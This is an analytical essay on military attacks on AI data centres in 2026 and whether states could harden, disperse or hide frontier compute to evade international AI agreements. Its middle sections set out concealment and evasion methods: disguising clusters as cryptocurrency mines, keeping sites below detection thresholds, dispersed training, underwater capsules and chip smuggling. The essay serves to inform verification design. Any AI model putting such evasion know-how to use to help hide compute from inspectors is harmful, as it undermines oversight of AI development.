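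The threats were also more believable than a peacetime threat would be, because the attackers were already at war and the owners had seen other data centres burn. An American threat against a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese threat against an American one, would carry a risk of nuclear war that Iran did not face when it attacked Bahrain.

Iran came closer to a conditional threat in October. Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of its parliament, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" and told governments and investors to deny money, land and energy to any AI or data company that helps military action against Iran. "Assist them and face our enforcement," he wrote. Gulf governments could comply, since they decide who gets land and energy. But the demand concerns which companies they host, and Iran did not ask for a cap on training or a way to check one.

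The Yandex strikes are the closest thing so far to an attack on a country's AI capability. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes them as part of a series that appeared to target Russia's plans to develop its own AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that the damaged sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which run on Nvidia A100 chips that Russia will struggle to replace. It describes the strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres and predicts they will hardly affect the global AI race. One Kremlin-aligned university estimates that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China.

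Most of the other targets were ordinary commercial cloud services, whose owners can cheaply guard against an attack by keeping copies of data, such as a bank's records, in another country. A frontier developer can copy a model's weights in the same way, but it can't keep a spare training cluster. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* puts the cost of an AI data centre at $50 billion or more per gigawatt (GW) of capacity, and says these sites tend to be far larger than the ones Iran hit. The owner of such a site therefore has more reason than a cloud company to harden or hide it, but its size makes it harder to hide.

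### The UAE redraws its AI campus

The UAE is the best-documented case of a government changing its plans for AI compute because of attacks. Iran launched more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the country during the war, according to The Wall Street Journal. The UAE also has one of the biggest AI projects outside the United States. It announced the project, a 5 GW campus covering 10 square miles (26 square km) of Abu Dhabi, when President Trump visited in May 2025. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster. G42 leads the work, and Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and brother of its president, controls the company.

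On 11 September, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported that the government was quietly revising the project, and had begun its review soon after Iran started firing at the Gulf. The report rests on six people who would not be named, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. They said that officials were considering air defences and some underground building, but only some of them described each change in detail:

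| Reported plan | Who told Reuters |
|---|---|
| A network of data centres across the country instead of one campus | Four of the six |
| Drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment | Three |
| The first phase continues, with some added protection from air attack | An industry executive and one other person |
| Facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains | The same two people |
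| Blast-resistant concrete, backup power and backup cooling | One |

Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect cost and timing. G42 said that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under continuous review to meet security standards. The two accounts could both be true, because builders can finish the first gigawatt on schedule while planners redesign the other four. The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, some of whom may also have spoken to Reuters, mention underground data centres and drone defences too, but only as ideas officials had floated.

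If the plan goes ahead, it will combine hardening with dispersal. The UAE is also considering underground construction at Dubai's new main airport (Warner 2026, *UAE infrastructure moves underground*), so officials seem to be protecting expensive infrastructure in general, not just AI facilities. Nobody suggests that they want to keep the airport secret. Companies in the United States, China and Europe had already put data centres in old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers.

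The dispersal would probably do little to hide the project. If planners divided the remaining 4 GW equally among ten sites, each would still draw 400 MW, more than six times as much as Russia's largest data centre. Inspectors could easily find sites of that size.

The UAE would also have difficulty hiding compute from the United States. Nvidia, Oracle, OpenAI and Cisco are partners in the project, and the UAE got access to American chips by agreeing to cut its AI ties with China. The UAE could lose that access if the United States caught it hiding a cluster. China has no such partner, so the UAE's behaviour is a poor guide to China's.

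The use of mountains is the part of the plan that would reduce what outsiders can see. But Reuters' sources connect it with sensitive data and don't say whether any frontier training would take place in the mountains.

Meanwhile, construction continues. In October an executive of a state-owned AI company told El Colombiano (*¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*) that work on Stargate UAE had "never stopped" and that the first 200 MW were almost finished. EnterpriseAM found that builders across the Gulf have generally carried on with more than $100 billion of large AI projects. They are paying much more for insurance, and supply shortages and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz have caused some delays.

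Iran's threats have not led Gulf governments to give up compute, but their customers are more hesitant. OpenAI had planned to take 20% of the Abu Dhabi campus, but The Wall Street Journal's sources say it still hasn't signed a lease. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making "good progress" with the UAE, but did not mention a lease. If companies do stay away, fear of attack will have limited the region's compute without any agreement. The world total might not fall, because companies could build the same capacity somewhere safer. Two Egyptian companies have already committed $400 million to winning some of that business.

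### Russia looks underground, east and abroad

Russian officials have been more open than Emirati ones about wanting protection. On 12 November the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that companies would do better to put data centres underground than to move them abroad. Life.ru's *Минцифры предложило переносить российские дата-центры под землю* (2026) adds that his ministry was already urging operators to consider underground sites. The ministry helps fund Life.ru, so the article is reliable on what the ministry wants, but not on whether companies will do it. Sostav's *Частные ЦОДы в России обязали резервировать 10% мощностей* reports that Rostelecom, the large Russian telecoms company, is also considering underground data centres.

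President Putin has also publicly ordered the government to approve a programme of data centres in coal-mining regions, beginning with the Kuzbass and Yakutia. CNews's *Путин поручил строить «дата-центры судного дня» в угледобывающих регионах России* (2026) calls them "doomsday data centres" in its headline. Both regions are in Asian Russia, thousands of kilometres from Ukraine, but coal regions can also supply a lot of power, so fear of drones may be only part of the reason.

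Companies need somewhere to move their computing sooner than that. Moscow reportedly has only about 50 MW of unused data centre capacity, and nearly 90% of Russia's cloud resources are in use. TechRadar, citing the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that interest in Kazakhstan and Belarus has risen sharply and that some businesses have begun moving work there. One industry specialist says they are arranging backups and keeping their main systems in Russia.

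Ukrainian companies had prepared earlier. *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів*, Interfax-Ukraine's version of a Scientific American article, reports that the hosting company MiroHost lost its Kyiv data centre to a Russian attack on 23 September. Only about one customer in 20 suffered, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. The UAE has similarly let some domestic companies move their data abroad while Amazon makes repairs, although it normally requires them to keep it in the country.

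Moving abroad is the response that owners have most clearly carried out, and it protects them without secrecy. Russia would have to attack a NATO member to destroy MiroHost's backups in Poland. A state that feared strikes on its AI programme could likewise rent compute in a country its rival did not dare to bomb. If the host country had joined the agreement, inspectors could count the chips there as they would any others, though they might not learn who was using them. Otherwise, the state could keep within the limit at home and exceed it abroad.

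Such an arrangement requires the tenant to trust the host. Russia will allow temporary use of foreign capacity in an emergency only if a government commission approves it and the FSB, Russia's security service, agrees.

The same decree requires the owners of private data centres in Russia to reserve 10% of their floor space and computing capacity for the state. They can use this reserve until the commission asks for it to run domestic information services, and must then hand it over within a day. CNews's *Дата-центры могут передать под временное управление за отказ резервировать мощности* (2026) reports that the digital ministry has warned that it might put operators that refuse under temporary outside management. The rules are meant to keep services running and have no obvious connection with AI training, but they mean that an inspector could no longer assume that a private owner controls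 everything inside the building.

### Has anyone hidden a data centre?

Before any attack, the UAE had announced the size and builders of Stargate UAE but not the campus's exact location in Abu Dhabi. Iran's April video included a map of the supposed site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people later confirmed to Reuters that the map was right and that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. It isn't clear how Iran found the site, but a construction project of that size employs many people and is easy to see from above, so Iran may not have needed special intelligence. The episode suggests that withholding an address does little to protect a large campus, although the UAE may never have tried very hard to hide the site.

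The closest thing to new concealment is in Russia, where Yandex opened another availability zone after the October strikes without giving its location. Yandex announced that the zone exists and sells space in it, so "secret", the word used in a Tom's Hardware headline, is rather strong. AWS also identifies its zones only by codes in public notices. An analyst at the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, told Scientific American that operators could hang nets or screens to obstruct aerial reconnaissance. These would hide what is on the roof and in the yard, but hardly the building itself.

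At least one operator, Amazon, has changed what it discloses after an attack. AWS's first notices on 1 March described a "localized power issue". About five hours later it said that objects had hit the building, and it mentioned drones only after about 35 hours. The delay could be ordinary caution in a confused situation. On 3 March AWS announced that it would send further updates directly to affected customers. Its public log then has no new entry for eight weeks, during which the second Bahrain zone was lost. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), an automatic record of the company's status page, marks the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, nine days before AWS announced that the whole Bahrain region was unavailable.

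AWS explained that it now understood the immediate phase of the event and wanted to communicate in a more targeted way. This is plausible, since few people besides its customers need to know which services are working. But detailed damage reports also help an attacker decide whether to strike again, so a company under attack has a reason to stop publishing them. When Iran hit the Bahrain site in July, Amazon declined to comment, and its September notice mentions only the damage done in March and April. Outsiders could still see extensive damage in satellite images, but they learned how much data Amazon had lost only when the company chose to disclose it.

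The evidence from 2026 supports the prediction that attacked states will harden and disperse their compute, though most of the hardening is still only planned. So far there is little support for the prediction that they will conceal their compute. That may be partly because the Gulf states that were attacked are selling computing power to foreign companies. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat quoted by Reuters, expects them to look for ways to reassure investors. Publicity about interceptors and thick concrete helps with that, whereas a secret data centre would attract few customers. A government training a model for its own use would not have this reason to be open.

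News reports will also miss successful concealment. Reuters learned about the UAE's plans because people briefed on them talked, and a project known to fewer people might never have reached the press. After Osirak, outsiders took ten years to discover the size of Iraq's secret programme, whereas the first attack on a data centre came only nine months before the strike on Dnipro.

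## Can the computing power for frontier AI be buried, dispersed or hidden?

The lack of news about hidden data centres could mean that nobody has built one, or that somebody has hidden one well. Engineering constraints help in judging which is more likely, because the owner of a frontier data centre has to hide its power supply, waste heat and chip deliveries as well as the building.

In September 2026, Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI hardware, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 MW. Studies of hidden projects usually consider a smaller cluster, equivalent to 100,000 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents to add them together. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130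 MW.

Burying or dispersing computing power can make it harder to hide. Satellites can photograph an excavation for years before the bunker is ready, and a project with many sites has many suppliers and employees who could reveal it.

### What would a bunker cost?

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a buried project would cost several hundred billion dollars, but they give no source and don't say how large a data centre they have in mind. They also expect cooling to be much harder than in smaller underground data centres, and the builders would find it very hard to fit in ten times as many chips if the project later needed them.

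In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, Jones (2026) reports Larry Hall's estimate that a new underground data centre in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice the price of one above ground. Hall owns Survival Condo, a Kansas company that deals in bunkers, so he has a commercial reason to make burial sound affordable. By his figures, a bunker the size of an average data centre might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers. Most of his clients want something smaller.

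Hall's price can still be used to estimate roughly what burying Colossus 2 would cost. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that a data centre drawing 10 MW fits in about 2,000 square metres. At that density, Colossus 2 would need about 190,000 square metres, or 2 million square feet. An underground shell of that size would cost about $4 billion at Hall's price, $2 billion more than a shell on the surface. At the Wall Street Journal's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, the whole data centre would cost about $47 billion, so burying it would add only about 4%.

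Hall's price is probably much too low for a cavern of that size. Even at ten times that price, the total would be about $86 billion. A project of perhaps 5 GW could plausibly cost several hundred billion dollars, though most of that would go on chips and other equipment that the owner would have to buy anyway. So cost alone probably wouldn't stop a rich government that considered the project vital.

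Delay is a stronger objection to burial. Hall expects an underground data centre to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate three to five times the normal period, which would mean four and a half to fifteen years. Hall gains if burial looks easy, while Hendrycks and colleagues' case for MAIM is stronger if it looks impractical. Neither estimate comes with an example of a finished bunker on this scale.

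A bunker could also be too small for frontier training by the time it was finished. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold each year since 2010. At that pace, a bunker designed for today's largest training run would have only about one-seventieth of the computing power needed for the largest run three years later. An agreement that froze frontier training would remove this disadvantage, because everyone else's training runs would stop growing while the violator built its bunker.

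### Getting the heat out

A buried data centre still has to get rid of its heat. If Colossus 2 were underground and cooled by water that warmed by 10°C, it would need about 23 cubic metres of water every second. The warm water would have to go into a river or the sea, or through cooling towers on the surface. Any towers would still be exposed to bombs, as would the substation and power lines.

A government could put a power plant underground too. Scher and Thiergart point out that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, enough for 100,000 H100s, so they think covert generation may be possible. That would hide the cluster from anyone studying the electricity grid, but the government would also have to keep a nuclear engineering project secret.

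Digging an underground data centre is conspicuous. A cavern for Colossus 2 with five-metre ceilings would require removing almost a million cubic metres of rock. Using an old mine would avoid much of this digging, and a working mine would provide a cover story for the lorries. Scher and Thiergart warn that methods for finding underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from other projects.

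Governments would have to decide on this kind of protection early, because a state that waits until a threat looks serious may have to replace its facilities. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government, warns in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" because their owners can't retrofit them to the necessary level of security.

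### Can developers train one model at distant sites?

Whether dispersal works depends on how much the chips must communicate. Chips that share one copy of a model exchange results many times in each training step, so they need to be close together. But a developer can put a complete copy of the model at each of several sites, train the copies on different data and combine their adjustments at the end of each step. This method needs much less communication between sites than splitting one copy across them.

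Distance causes little delay by itself. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 km through optical fibre and back. One such round trip per step would add less than three hours to a training run of 500,000 steps.

The volume of data is a bigger problem. Sites training a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) might have to send two terabytes after every step. Over a connection carrying one terabit per second, that takes 16 seconds. If the step itself took ten seconds and the chips had to wait for the transfer, they would be idle for more than half the time. The owner could lay more fibre or have the sites exchange results less often.

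In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of chips communicate less often. Eight groups, each working alone for hundreds of steps at a time, matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication, though only on small models of up to 400 million parameters. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on three continents, and reported that its machines spent 83% of the time computing when the work was spread that widely. Frontier training runs use thousands of times as much compute as that run did.

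Google said in 2023 that it had trained the largest of its first Gemini models, a frontier model at the time, on chips in multiple data centres. It didn't say how much efficiency it lost by doing so. Google also connected the sites with its own fast network and had no reason to hide them.

The boldest claim for dispersed computing comes from China, where a network linking computing centres in 40 cities across about 2,000 km began operating in December 2025. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats a Chinese media report that the combined centres are 98% as efficient as a single one. Introl, which sells data centre services, adds that the result still needs validation. A network can also be efficient by running separate jobs in separate cities, so the figure doesn't show that a single frontier training run spread across those cities would lose only 2% of its efficiency.

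Training at a handful of large, well-connected sites is therefore realistic. Training at dozens of small sites looks possible for a government that accepts some waste, but the public results are for much smaller models.

### Fifty smaller sites

If an owner split the 946 MW of Colossus 2 equally among 50 sites, each would draw about 19 MW and hold the equivalent of about 15,000 H100s. That is more than enough to hold a complete copy of a large model, but each site would still be large for a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that only 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, although this is probably an undercount.

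Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place beside a small building. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. An image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed four smaller ones. This is only one open-source study, and the owners of those buildings weren't trying to disguise them.

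To keep each site below 10 MW, the owner would need at least 95 sites. At about 1 MW each, it would need almost 950. These could use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, so they would be hard to pick out from above. But the owner would have to staff, supply and connect them all.

More sites also mean more chances for somebody to talk. If each of 50 sites independently had a 5% chance of being exposed in a year, the chance that all of them would stay secret that year would be about 8%. One exposed site needn't reveal the other 49, but shared suppliers and network connections would give investigators leads.

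Dispersing compute protects it against bombs even when it fails to keep the compute secret. If the computing power were split evenly across 50 sites, a rival that destroyed one would remove only 2% of it. To stop the project, the rival would have to find most of the other sites, and satellite images can't easily show which of several hundred data centres are working together.

### Looking for undeclared compute

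Building permits and company documents can reveal some of what satellites miss. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI combines these records with satellite images to map American data centres and estimate their power. Koopmanschap and Barten say the group has located sites containing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The other 85% aren't necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI was looking only for the largest facilities. Intelligence agencies would also have informants, intercepted messages and better images.

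Electricity use can also help reveal a data centre, because its demand stays almost flat while most commercial buildings use less power at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have almost flat demand, so a state could disguise an AI cluster as one of them. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, and some use as much as 500 MW. Outsiders would also need records from the state's utilities to search its grid properly.

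Infrared images can show heat from buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) recommends using them together with ordinary images, news reports and inspections of suspicious sites. It also suggests getting information from data centre suppliers, since data centres contain many specialized components besides chips. A state might hide its chips inside a declared data centre, where the power supply and cooling towers wouldn't attract attention. The paper proposes checking the building's design for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

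Chip sales provide the best estimate of how many chips could be missing. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but it is still far more than the 100,000 chips usually considered.

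Sales records also become less useful when smugglers resell the chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. At Scher and Thiergart's rate of power use per chip, running that many H100s takes about 860 MW, nearly as much as Colossus 2.

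Buyers of smuggled chips mainly had to evade American export officials, not satellites, and many of the chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres. The number smuggled shows how easily sellers can lose track of chips. CNAS (2025) reports that smugglers used foreign shell companies and labelled shipments as tea or toys. According to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025), American authorities have hidden location trackers in shipments of servers, but only in selected ones that they were already investigating.

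### Data centres on the seabed

Putting chips underwater might seem to solve the cooling problem and hide the data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines existing underwater data centres, works out what a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents would need, and estimates how outsiders might detect it.

Companies have built only small underwater data centers. Microsoft kept a sealed capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. Less than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial capsules off Hainan. A frontier cluster would draw 150 to 200 MW, which Teague and colleagues estimate would require 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, covering 1.7 to 9 hectares.

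Undersea cables can already carry that much power, and seawater would take away the heat. Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one every half hour. Technicians fix many faults by unplugging a connector or cleaning dust from a fibre, which they can't do inside a sealed capsule. A government could install a lot of spare equipment, but training would take longer and cost more.

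Once the cluster was running, it would be hard to find:

- **Heat:** A current of more than about 0.17 metres per second would dilute the heat until the surface warmed by less than 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. In calm water the rise could be between 0.7 and 2.4°C, so the builder would avoid sheltered bays and lakes.
- **Sound:** The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz. A listening buoy would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km to hear them, inside the territorial waters of the state that was hiding the cluster. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make similar sounds.
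- **Satellite images:** Neither cameras nor radar can show capsules 30 metres down.

Teague and colleagues think that outsiders would have a much better chance of noticing an undersea site during construction. Only 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines, which need similar pressure vessels. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 or 30 of them could lay the power cable. Satellites can follow these ships and watch the shipyards, and frequent repair visits would give outsiders more chances to notice the site.

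They conclude that underwater data centres are possible but an unlikely way to cheat. They expect mines, excavated caverns and buildings disguised as ordinary industry to be easier, mainly because technicians can walk in. They didn't study those alternatives in the same detail, so the comparison is a judgement. A government worried about attack has another reason to stay on land. The 2022 explosions on the Nord Stream gas pipelines showed that somebody can sabotage seabed equipment and leave investigators struggling to prove who did it.

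### How much could a state hide?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how much computing power China could hide. Its *Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China control nearly all AI chips. According to an estimate quoted in a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group gives this range an 80% probability, assuming that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both governments carry out their plans competently.

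The comment's median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents because the plan's forecast is that the world will have far more chips by the time the agreement starts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, says about 1.5% of existing chips might stay hidden.

These figures measure how much a state could divert, not the probability that its rival would eventually find the project. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. The one-year head start also matters, because a government that expects to be bombed may begin hiding chips long before anyone negotiates a limit, and could then hide more.

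Whether that amount is dangerous depends on where the limit is set. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals to ban training runs above a fixed number of calculations, with caps from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would need to reach three of these levels, assuming that each H100 performs 400 trillion useful calculations per second, about 40% of its maximum.

| H100s in hidden cluster | Approximate power | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
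|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

A state that wanted to exceed the highest cap within a year would need about 79,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a cluster of 100,000 difficult to hide, though they can't rule out a hidden one. But a cluster of 1,000, which could exceed the lowest cap in a month, would look unremarkable from above. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 20 times as many calculations as that cap allows, so such a violation wouldn't by itself produce a frontier model. It would become more serious as better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips.

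Newer chips also make a given amount of compute easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart say that chips' computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continues for three years, the equivalent of 100,000 H100s will need about 32 MW instead of 130 MW. But the owner would have to obtain the new chips, which is much harder if other states track them from the factory.

### The United States, China and everyone else

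The United States has the most compute to divert. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. An American project could take 1% of the world total without much effect on the rest of the industry. But private companies own most of the chips, and outsiders can learn a great deal from their building permits, investors and former employees. The United States could harden or disperse its data centres openly more easily than it could keep a large one secret.

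One percent of the world total would have been about a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI could attribute to Chinese companies. Chinese developers would notice the loss, although smuggled chips would make up for some of it. Concealing the chips would probably be easier in China than in the United States, because the Chinese government has more control over utilities, land and the press. China also makes some of its own chips, which leave no invoices with foreign suppliers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* still treats the country's total as an open question, and a rival that doesn't know the total can't easily tell whether some of it is missing.

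Most other states would struggle to build a secret frontier cluster. Even those that can afford tunnels, such as the UAE, have to import their chips, and the seller can count them. Russia's largest data centre, at 63 MW, has less than half the power that 100,000 H100s would need. A smaller state is much more likely to manage a cluster of a few thousand chips, which could fit in an ordinary building and needn't go underground.

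## Do threats push AI programmes into military hands?

A government that can't hide a frontier data centre can still guard it with soldiers. Moving compute under military or intelligence control usually takes several steps, and outsiders can look for signs of each.

| Step | What outsiders might observe |
|---|---|
| Military guards and air defence | Troops at the gates, radars and interceptors in satellite images |
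| Sites on or near bases | Building work inside a military perimeter, leases of military land |
| Classified staff and research | Job advertisements that require security clearance, researchers who stop publishing |
| Military funding and command | Defence contracts, officials who decide what the chips run |

A government can take these steps in a different order, or take one without the others. Soldiers can guard a data centre whose owner still decides what to train and whom to hire, and a company can do classified work in an unguarded office park.

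### From air defence to state control

Companies can't protect a data centre from missiles by themselves. The security consultant John Bekisz told Jones that owners have long used vehicle barriers, blast-proof windows and reinforced doors against car bombs and smuggled explosives, but that missiles had "not been the top priority". Businesses that rent Amazon's servers may want a guarantee that the strikes won't happen again, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations, neither Amazon nor the other big American cloud companies in the Gulf can reasonably give one.

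The owner therefore has to turn to the state, which may want something in return. Air defence crews need land for their radars and launchers, and some control over who comes near them. A government that pays for the crews may expect priority use of the chips. Armed forces also keep the weak points of their defences secret, so they may want to vet the company's staff and restrict what it publishes about the site.

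But protection doesn't always lead to military control. Armies defend ports, refineries and airports without running them, and the interceptors that the UAE is considering would protect a campus built for commercial customers. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, call data centres "key terrain" that commanders must plan to defend in a war. They warn that if much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen giant campuses, such as an 11 GW site in Texas, planners will have to work out how to protect them from sabotage, cyberattacks and military strikes. They don't propose that the armed forces take over the campuses. The article gives their own views, so it is evidence of what military planners are thinking about and not of American policy.

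### When does a data centre become a lawful target?

Military involvement can also make an attack easier to justify. The law of armed conflict applies to both sides in a war, whoever started it, and forbids attacks on civilian objects. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data centre loses this protection, and becomes a "military objective", only if it meets two conditions:

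1. It makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. "Use" means what it does now, and "purpose" means what its owner intends it to do later.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A data centre that processes intelligence, supports the planning of operations or runs military AI easily meets the first condition, but one that only stores personnel records for civilian park rangers does not. The particular building has to serve the armed forces, so a defence contract isn't enough. This matters because the big cloud companies all have such contracts. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share in a $9 billion Pentagon cloud programme. Under these rules, only server farms that do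 military work would have the same status as bomb factories, although The Intercept (2026) suggests that server farms may now have that status.

A data centre can be a military objective only if an army is using it or plans to, so training a model that an army later adopts isn't enough. A rival might still want to bomb a commercial training run because the finished model could bring military dominance. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* says that an attacker who relies on future use needs reliable evidence that the enemy intends it, not worst-case assumptions. A commercial developer could therefore claim some legal protection, which it would probably lose if the defence ministry took over the project. A peacetime strike would also be subject to the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, whoever ran the data centre.

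Under the majority view, military work in one part of a building can make the whole building a military objective, even if most of its servers belong to banks or hospitals. The attacker must still consider whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. The United States and Israel hold that damage to the civilian servers inside doesn't count towards that harm, while the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that it does.

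Moving a data centre onto a base has less legal effect, because an attacker must judge each structure separately, but it still puts the data centre close to things an enemy may attack. Air defence systems are military objectives by nature, so a government that installs interceptors to protect a commercial campus places a lawful target beside it. In March, a drone came down near Amazon's Bahrain data centre and damaged it, and it wasn't clear whether Iran had aimed at the data centre or at something else.

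The law did not prevent the attacks of 2026. No public evidence showed that any army was using the Amazon sites that Iran hit in March, and Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the strikes likely war crimes. But *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard justified them by claiming that the sites supported enemy military and intelligence work. Losing civilian status probably matters most when the attacker has military lawyers who can stop a strike. It matters less if the attacker is the United States, which also claims a right to hit things that merely sustain an enemy's ability to fight, such as oil exports that pay for a war. Most states reject that interpretation, but it might be stretched to cover a profitable AI company.

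A building becomes civilian again when its military use ends and nobody has good reason to expect it to resume. An owner can show this fairly easily if the military work was public, but a rival has little way of knowing that classified work has stopped. The secrecy that protects a military project can therefore leave the building exposed to attack after the project ends.

The law also gives armies a reason to use separate data centres, because they must take feasible steps to protect civilians from attack. South Korea has one for its armed forces, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. Amazon makes self-contained data centres that the Pentagon can deploy. But a frontier cluster is so expensive that a government may prefer to share one with commercial users. Israel has done this with ordinary cloud computing because private companies offered better technology.

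### China's Third Front

Fear of attack once led China to build hundreds of factories in remote places and keep the programme secret. In the early 1960s most Chinese factories stood near the eastern coast, where a few strikes could have crippled the country's ability to fight. Relations with the United States and the Soviet Union were getting worse. In 1964 Mao Zedong rejected a draft of the next five-year plan and ordered a new military-industrial base, called the Third Front, in the mountains of the interior. According to *Introduction* (Kendall and Meyskens, 2024), planners had to place key factories close to mountains, "dispersed and hidden", and some went into caves. Coastal and central provinces built smaller versions in their own mountains.

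Fear of attack probably caused this. According to Naughton (2024), in *The “Third Front” after Sixty Years*, construction began in the south-west, when American forces in Vietnam seemed the greatest danger, and shifted to the north-west as the Soviet threat grew. When tensions eased in the late 1970s, the leadership turned back to the coast. Naughton also links the programme to the wider militarization of society during the Cultural Revolution, so domestic politics contributed too.

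The Third Front took nearly 40% of the national budget for capital construction between 1964 and 1980. About four million urban workers moved inland with their families, and 11 million rural people worked on the construction sites. 2,100 workers died building one railway. The government sent some of its best workers and machinery inland, but many plants produced nothing. The No. 2 Auto Works, spread over several mountain valleys in Hubei, made very few trucks there and eventually moved to Wuhan.

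Naughton concludes that the Third Front provided no concrete military benefit. Nobody attacked China, so the factories were never tested in war, but he doubts that small, half-finished plants would have been much use after a nuclear war. The closest parallel to AI is a military electronics complex in Guizhou province, which ran into immense difficulties. Its firms later opened offices in Shenzhen, on the coast, and moved many operations to the suburbs of the provincial capital. Frontier training would probably suffer even more in remote valleys, because it needs a lot of power and very fast connections.

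The programme stayed secret for a long time. Chinese media wrote about individual projects without mentioning that they belonged to the Third Front. Naughton, an American economist, first came across the name in 1982, in an economics article at Wuhan University that complained that 100 billion yuan had been wasted. He had collected more than a hundred references to it by the time he left China. His 1988 article, *The Third Front*, published 24 years after the programme began, was the first serious study of the whole programme.

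Foreign intelligence services could see more than scholars could. The CIA's *Chinese Industry From Air* describes an "almost complete blackout" of information about Chinese industry, though photographs from U-2 spy planes filled some of the gaps. China wouldn't tell foreign suppliers where their equipment was going or let their technicians install it, even though this often meant losing the guarantees. The blackout covered industry in general, so the Third Front can't explain all of it. A photograph can show that a factory exists, but it took Naughton years of reading to work out how the factories fitted together. Investigators looking for a dispersed AI project would have a similar task.

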